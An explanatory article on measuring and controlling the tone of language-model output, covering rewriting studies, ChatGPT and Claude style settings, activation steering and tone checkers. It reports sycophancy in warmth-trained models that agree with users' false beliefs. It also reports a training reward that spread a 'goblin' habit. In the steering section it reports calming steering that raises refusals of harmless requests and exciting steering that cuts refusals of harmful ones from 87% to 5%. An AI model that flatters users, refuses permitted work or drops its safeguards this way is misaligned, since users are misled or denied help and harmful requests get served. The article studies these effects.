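Rewriting has a more consistent effect on tone in workplace emails. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game for *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* in which players write emails as a human resources officer, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. They collected more than 600 emails written by people, by models, and by models rewriting people's drafts. Gemini 3 Flash rated each paragraph for empathy and formality from 1 to 7.

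Most of the models' emails scored high on both empathy and formality, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's drafts, they moved the tone towards their own usual one, and the drafts furthest from it moved most. One player's draft told an employee with childcare problems that "we are a very rigid company". Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite opened by congratulating him on his newborn son, and was rated 5 points higher for empathy and 1.8 points higher for formality.

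Some of this movement was requested. The instructions for the private-office email asked for a "warm, professional email", and the models were supposed to improve the drafts, not preserve their tone. The player's draft about the rigid company does not mention a newborn, so Claude evidently also saw the scenario and could work towards its goal. The ratings also have little human validation, since two people checked them on only four emails. But a shift of several points on a seven-point scale is unlikely to be a scoring error, and a user who wanted a blunt email to stay blunt would not have got one.

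Nguyen and colleagues then made the opposite request, asking Qwen 3 30B to rewrite models' emails to score 1 out of 7 on both empathy and formality. It failed until the prompt included human-written examples of cold, informal emails, and even then only some of the rewrites came out as requested.

Asking for two qualities at once may not be the reason for this failure. The output of Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model also changed too little when the prompt gave a number out of seven for a single quality. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for low empathy and low formality requested separately, which would show whether asking for both made the failure worse.

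People's cold, informal emails are unusual text for Qwen. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. Qwen's perplexity was 39 on these emails and 2.5 on similar emails written by models. Tone explains only part of that gap, since Qwen's perplexity on people's other emails was still 16. Spelling mistakes and threats probably also raise it.

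A cold but formal email, such as a dismissal notice, might be even harder. Neither people nor models wrote many of these in the game, and the players' coldest emails were mostly informal. A request for one would therefore combine qualities that don't usually occur together, as would a request for text that is more formal but easier to read.

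## Tone control in deployed systems

ChatGPT users can choose a tone from menus as well as ask for one in the prompt. One menu offers a few named styles, and another raises or lowers the warmth and enthusiasm of every reply. These controls reach far more people than the experimental prompts described so far, but there is much less evidence about how well they work.

### ChatGPT's settings

The first menu dates from 12 November 2025, when OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a new model and eight base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Some had existed earlier that year under other names (Friendly was Listener, and Efficient was Robot). The settings for warmth and enthusiasm followed on 19 December, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. Similar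 settings control emojis and the use of headers and lists.

These three positions were still available in early December 2026. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains what each should do. Setting warmth to More should make replies sound more sincere and kind, while Less should make them "more emotionally neutral" without making them shorter or less complete. For enthusiasm, More should add excitement and curiosity, and Less should make replies calmer and more objective. Both scales therefore run from neutral to pleasant. The closest option to an unpleasant tone is the Cynical style, which OpenAI describes as sarcastic and irreverent but not hostile.

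The help page illustrates each setting with a reply to someone who wants tips for a job interview. The two replies for warmth are both 26 words long, but the warm one opens with "You've got this" and gives three pieces of advice, while the neutral one gives five, including to research the company and confirm the logistics. These replies only illustrate what ChatGPT might write, so they aren't evidence that warmer replies contain less advice, but they show why a test should count the advice as well as the words. The neutral replies for warmth and enthusiasm are so alike that a reader could hardly tell which reply goes with which setting.

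OpenAI's examples of the base styles don't always fit their descriptions. OpenAI's help page on personalities describes the Professional style as formal and polished, but the style's sample answer about teaching a raccoon tennis includes the line "you're not going to get a furry little Serena Williams out of it". By September 2026 the help page no longer listed Nerdy, which left seven styles.

The base styles apply to ChatGPT's own replies. If a user asks for an email, a social media post or a résumé, OpenAI says that ChatGPT will follow the instructions and context instead of the selected style. A shop owner who has chosen Friendly must therefore still ask for a warm tone in a refund email. Saved memories and instructions given during a conversation can also weaken or override a style. Anyone testing these settings should start from an account with no memories, because otherwise the results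 may reflect the memories as well as the style.

### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have measured and published how much these settings change the tone of ChatGPT's replies. A reporter who tried them for a weekend wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that they took effect instantly and worked as promised. One person's trial can't show how often a reply misses the chosen tone or whether choosing More warmth also changes the content.

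The results for Llama, Qwen and older GPT models don't show how well OpenAI's settings work. OpenAI can train its models to respond to its own settings, and the history of the Nerdy style shows that it has done so, so the settings could work very well. A test would need only a fixed set of questions, each asked several times at Less, Default and More. It couldn't calculate gain, because OpenAI gives no target value for More, but it could check whether the measured tone increases from Less to Default to More and whether the differences are large compared with the variation between repeated answers.

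OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives figures on one side effect of training a style. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy style produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward was higher for outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions increased by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs can reinforce such a habit.

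OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, used the words even more, although it never had the style. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Goblin metaphors are harmless, but by the same process, training one style could make replies warmer or more sarcastic for users who never selected it. A test of More warmth should therefore also check whether Default has changed since the previous model.

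### Claude's styles

Anthropic offered something similar for Claude, but without levels of emotion. Its *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* announced three presets, Formal, Concise and Explanatory, along with custom styles that users could create by uploading writing samples. According to *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic is removing all three presets and converting custom styles into skills, which are saved instructions that Claude can load. Users have to turn the converted styles back on themselves.

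Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that developers who want a warmer product add this to the prompt: "Use a warm, collaborative tone. Acknowledge the user's framing before answering." The second sentence is probably more useful because it describes a specific action that a developer can check for in the response.

Developers who want a finer scale than More, Default and Less can define one in a prompt. The prompt in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of how people perceive ChatGPT's personality, used a scale from 1 to 5 for each of eight traits and instructed the model to make differences between levels "clear and unambiguous, not subtle". That instruction is a sensible way to keep the tone from being too weak, but it can also lead the model to exaggerate. Exaggeration is more acceptable in an experiment on perception than in a shop's email.

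### What different products need

In customer service, the direction of the tone matters more than its exact level. A customer reading one email can't tell whether the shop wanted a warmth of 0.6 or 0.8, and extra warmth may not help much. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises earlier research in which friendly chatbots seemed more sociable, while direct ones could seem clearer and more efficient, and notes that a friendly style may improve the experience without improving the result. A somewhat cool refund email is therefore a small fault, but a cheerful reply to someone closing a dead parent's account is a serious one that the customer may post online. The developer of a service bot should put more effort into finding such replies than into adjusting the average tone.

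Long conversations need a separate test. Gemma's replies grew despairing after repeated rejection, which suggests that the test should include customers who turn down every solution as well as polite ones.

A tutor also needs only roughly the right tone, encouraging but not gushing. The greater danger is that the tutor becomes too agreeable to correct mistakes. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, so a tutor made warmer in this way might agree with a pupil's wrong answers.

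Asking for warmth in a prompt may be safer than training for it. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested persona prompts on two models over 1,800 runs and found that the prompts had no effect on how often Claude Sonnet flattered users or agreed with them against the facts. But their personas included instructions such as "be creative" and "be thorough", which are quite different from "be warm", and other models may respond differently. A tutoring company can test this on its own product by giving the AI tutor the same wrong answers with and without the instruction to be warm, and counting how many it corrects each time.

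Support for distressed users has the least room for error. In the Oxford study, the warm models were most likely to confirm false beliefs when the user sounded sad. If a user is sure that a friend who has gone quiet hates them, the model should be kind without agreeing. An average warmth score is almost useless for judging safety here, because one callous or falsely reassuring reply can do lasting harm. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If 300 test conversations contain no bad reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so a service with 10,000 conversations a month could have 100 bad ones.

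These priorities are reversed when developers test a service bot by having models play customers, because the exact level of emotion then matters. If the simulated customers are less angry than the developer requested, the bot may never be tested on a furious one. If they cheer up after a few friendly lines, as Fazzi and colleagues' unhappy characters did, the bot will look better at calming people than it is. A single off-target line does little harm, because the developer can discard it.

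A developer who needs complaints at different levels of anger can generate many opening complaints, score them, and sort them by the tone they have instead of the tone requested. A complaint that came out only mildly annoyed goes into the "mildly annoyed" group, even if the prompt asked for rage. Sorting fails if the model never writes anything strong enough for one of the groups. Sorting the opening complaints also can't keep a character angry for a whole conversation, so later lines need scoring too.

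### Why a new model needs a new test

The effect of a tone prompt depends on the model's default tone, which changes between versions. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as warmer by default than GPT-5. In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more concise and direct in its migration guide. In its documentation for Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells developers whose products rely on a specific voice to re-evaluate their style prompts against the new baseline.

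An invented example shows why nobody can work out in advance how a tone instruction will affect a new model. Suppose a model's ordinary replies score 0.1 for warmth, and the instruction "Use a warm tone" raises them to 0.5. Its successor's ordinary replies score 0.3. If the instruction adds the same amount as before, the new replies will score 0.7, and customers may find them cloying. If it brings replies to the same level of warmth whatever the default, they will stay at 0.5. If the new default already meets the new model's standard for "warm", the instruction will change nothing and they will score 0.3. As described earlier, a phrase that works for one model also may not work for the next.

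Users with a saved setting face the same uncertainty. Someone who set warmth to "More" because the old default felt cold may find that setting too warm after an update.

The number of messages a developer needs to test depends on which change they want to detect. Detecting a change in average warmth of half a standard deviation takes about 63 messages from each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a rise in off-target messages from 2% to 4% with the same chance takes about 1,140 from each. A developer who compares only a few dozen emails may therefore find that the average tone is fine but miss a doubling of off-target emails. Both models should answer the same requests and be rated by the same scorer, because updating a judge model can make the tone appear to change when it hasn't.

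### What each remedy costs

When the test shows a fault, the developer has several remedies besides rewording the request.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Extra cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few texts in the right tone | A longer prompt |
| Several drafts, keeping the best | A tone scorer | One more generation and one more score per draft |
| A tone checker | A tone scorer, and a plan for flagged messages | One score, plus the work on flagged messages |
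| Steering of internal activations | Access to the model's internals, and usually texts labelled by tone | Almost none |

Examples are the first choice because they take little effort and work with any model. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* advises developers to show the voice they want instead of listing what to avoid. The main risk is choosing bad examples. In Sahler and Jentzsch's test, poorly chosen examples gave GPT-3.5 a lower score than a plain instruction did.

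Having the model write several drafts costs more but can yield texts that it seldom produces, as it did in Chang and colleagues' tests of formality and reading difficulty. This approach is better suited to a user who wants one very good email than to a company that sends thousands. Developers who can train their own model can also train it on more extreme examples, though Llama still fell well short of the requested strength after such training.

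### Steering a model's activations

Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers that the model computes as it writes. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* explains how to find the right change. To steer towards anger, the researchers ran angry Reddit comments through a Llama 3 model and averaged its activations at each layer. They did the same for comments with other emotions, and subtracted that average from the first. The difference is the style vector $v$. During writing they replaced the activations $a$ at every layer with

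$$\hat a = a + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength, which a developer can connect directly to a slider.

In the human evaluation, 190 English speakers rated texts steered at eight strengths, with ten people assigned to each of 19 prompts. They scored every text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy it was to understand. Ratings for disgust rose most, as described earlier. Between no steering and the highest strength, ratings for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80, for sadness from 1.35 to 3.54 and for anger from 0.91 to 3.10. The unsteered texts scored 2.57 for joy, higher than for any other emotion, which is another sign that the default tone is pleasant.

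The clarity of the texts held up to a strength of about 0.15, then fell, most steeply for disgust and surprise. Ratings for fear and disgust were highest at 0.35, so a developer who wants clear text has to give up much of the emotional range. Readers also found the angry texts more disgusted and sadder, which may suit the insulted guard in the game but would spoil a firm letter of complaint.

These ratings also give reason to doubt tone checks that rely on one reader or one classifier. For the five emotions that could be steered, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Averages over ten readers reached 0.71 to 0.87. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of text quality, but according to the results section this figure is for emotion. It is also an average of correlations that each compare only eight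 points, the mean ratings at the eight strengths. A classifier can follow such averages well and still judge single messages poorly. On texts steered towards anger, the anger score from the study's classifier rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5.

### Steering compared with asking

The human evaluation included no texts produced by simply prompting for an emotion, so it can't show whether steering is better than a prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It sets each target at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest target is just to be enthusiastic, the next specifies a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the most specific requires a particular word, "hooray". The levels don't vary the strength of the emotion, so the study doesn't test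 "slightly" against "very".

GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. Xu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. The table gives the combined scores for sentiment, averaged here over the three models.

| Method | Broad target | Manner | Exact word |
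|---|---|---|---|
| No request or steering | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| Request in the prompt | 3.15 | 3.17 | 2.79 |
| Request with three examples | 3.39 | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 2.69 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Steering, trained vector | 2.92 | 2.57 | 1.18 |

Prompting did better than steering at every level of specificity. The gap was small for the broad target and very large for the exact word, which steering by a difference of averages almost never produced. That method is close to the one behind the style vectors. An average over many enthusiastic texts plausibly captures their general manner but not one particular word. A developer who needs "hooray" can ask for it in the prompt and check that it appears in the output.

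The three examples raised the average, but in Gemma they lowered the score for the exact word from 2.99 to 2.71. In further tests with up to 16 examples, the first few produced most of the improvement for the broader targets.

Steering did express the broad target, sentiment, more strongly in one case. Gemma scored 3.27 for sentiment with a trained vector, compared with 2.97 with a prompt that included examples. The steered replies still had a lower combined score (3.21 against 3.35) because they lost more in instruction following or fluency. Stronger steering tends to increase that loss. Steering may therefore be worth trying when a prompted model's replies are too mild, but the developer has to find the strength at which the replies start to get worse.

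### What else steering changes

Sun and colleagues looked for steering directions that change valence (how pleasant the text is) and arousal (how activated it is) instead of single emotions. They computed vectors for 27 emotions, had the model rate each emotion's name for pleasantness and activation, and fitted two perpendicular directions that best reproduced those ratings. Steering along the arousal direction changed the text's arousal with hardly any effect on valence, but it was much better at raising arousal than at lowering it. The strongest calming setting lowered average arousal only from about 0.15 to 0.07 on a scale from -1 to 1, so the text was still slightly excited.

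The effect on refusals was far larger. The strongest calming setting raised Llama's refusal rate on OKTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, from 20% to 86%. The strongest exciting setting lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench's harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Higher arousal also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens through individual words. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from words that begin a compliant answer, such as "sure", so steering a model towards calm also makes refusal words more likely. A support service that steered its model towards calm could end up with one that refuses more customers' requests.

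These figures come from extreme settings, and milder ones would do less damage. Sun and colleagues also found that emotional prompts shift the model's activations in corresponding ways. Developers who only add "stay calm" to a prompt would therefore be wise to check refusals too, though the effect is likely to be smaller.

Most companies can't use steering to control tone because they use commercial models whose activations they can't change. Steering is a realistic option for a game studio that runs an open model on its own computers and wants fine control over how angry a guard character sounds.

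### Checking 10,000 messages

Examples and steering both change the typical output, while a checker looks for exceptions, which requires a rule for what counts as a miss. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, a casual reply must contain at least two colloquial markers, such as "gonna" or "oh", and no formal opening or sign-off, while a "consultative" reply may contain at most one such marker. The rule applies only to what the assistant says to its user, not to text such as an email it drafts for somebody else. Rules like these always give the same result for the same reply, but they are easier to write for formality than for warmth, and a reply containing "gonna" and "oh" can still be unkind.

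A judge model can assess tones that have no countable signs. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a response reflects the intended style, with the instruction to "answer no only if the response clearly lacks the intended style". Under this instruction the judge passes doubtful cases, so it will raise few false alarms but miss more faults. Operators of a service for distressed users would want the judge to fail doubtful cases instead.

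Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages, and 2% of them miss the requested tone. Its checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are typical of a rare fault and a fairly good checker.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| On target | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

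Only 27% of the flagged messages are actually off-target, because there are so many good messages that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The checker is still worth having. At a minute per message, a person could read the 670 flagged messages in about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. Of the messages that pass, 0.2% are off-target, a tenth of the share before checking.

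If off-target messages were rarer, a larger share of the flagged messages would be false alarms. With 20 off-target messages in 10,000, the same checker would catch 18 and raise 499 false alarms, so only about one in 29 flagged messages would be off-target. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading carefully.

The company could have the model rewrite the flagged messages instead. If every rewrite has the same 2% chance of missing, about 13 of the 670 will be off-target, and the checker will let one or two of them through. But the misses probably have causes that remain on the second attempt, such as an odd complaint or an ambiguous instruction. If half of the 180 caught misses go wrong again, about ten off-target rewrites will pass, and 30 off-target messages in all will reach customers. The checker will also flag about 120 rewrites again. A person should read those, because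 a message that has failed twice is likely to need a different answer, not just a different tone.

A checker's error rates depend on the tone, so a company can't use another product's rates. A checker as weak on assertiveness as GPT-4.1 was in the StepWrite test would wrongly flag about 5,700 of 9,800 good assertive emails, although it would probably do well with apologies.

The 90% is the hardest figure to establish. If the company reads 1,000 random messages, it will find about 20 off-target ones. A checker that flags 18 of them appears to catch 90%, but the true rate could be between 68% and 99%. At 68%, 64 of the 200 bad messages would get through instead of 20. The company could get more test cases by writing off-target messages on purpose, but deliberate misses are likely to be more obvious than accidental ones and would make the checker look better than it is. It would be safer to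 collect real misses that customers and staff report over several months, and keep them for testing the next checker and model.
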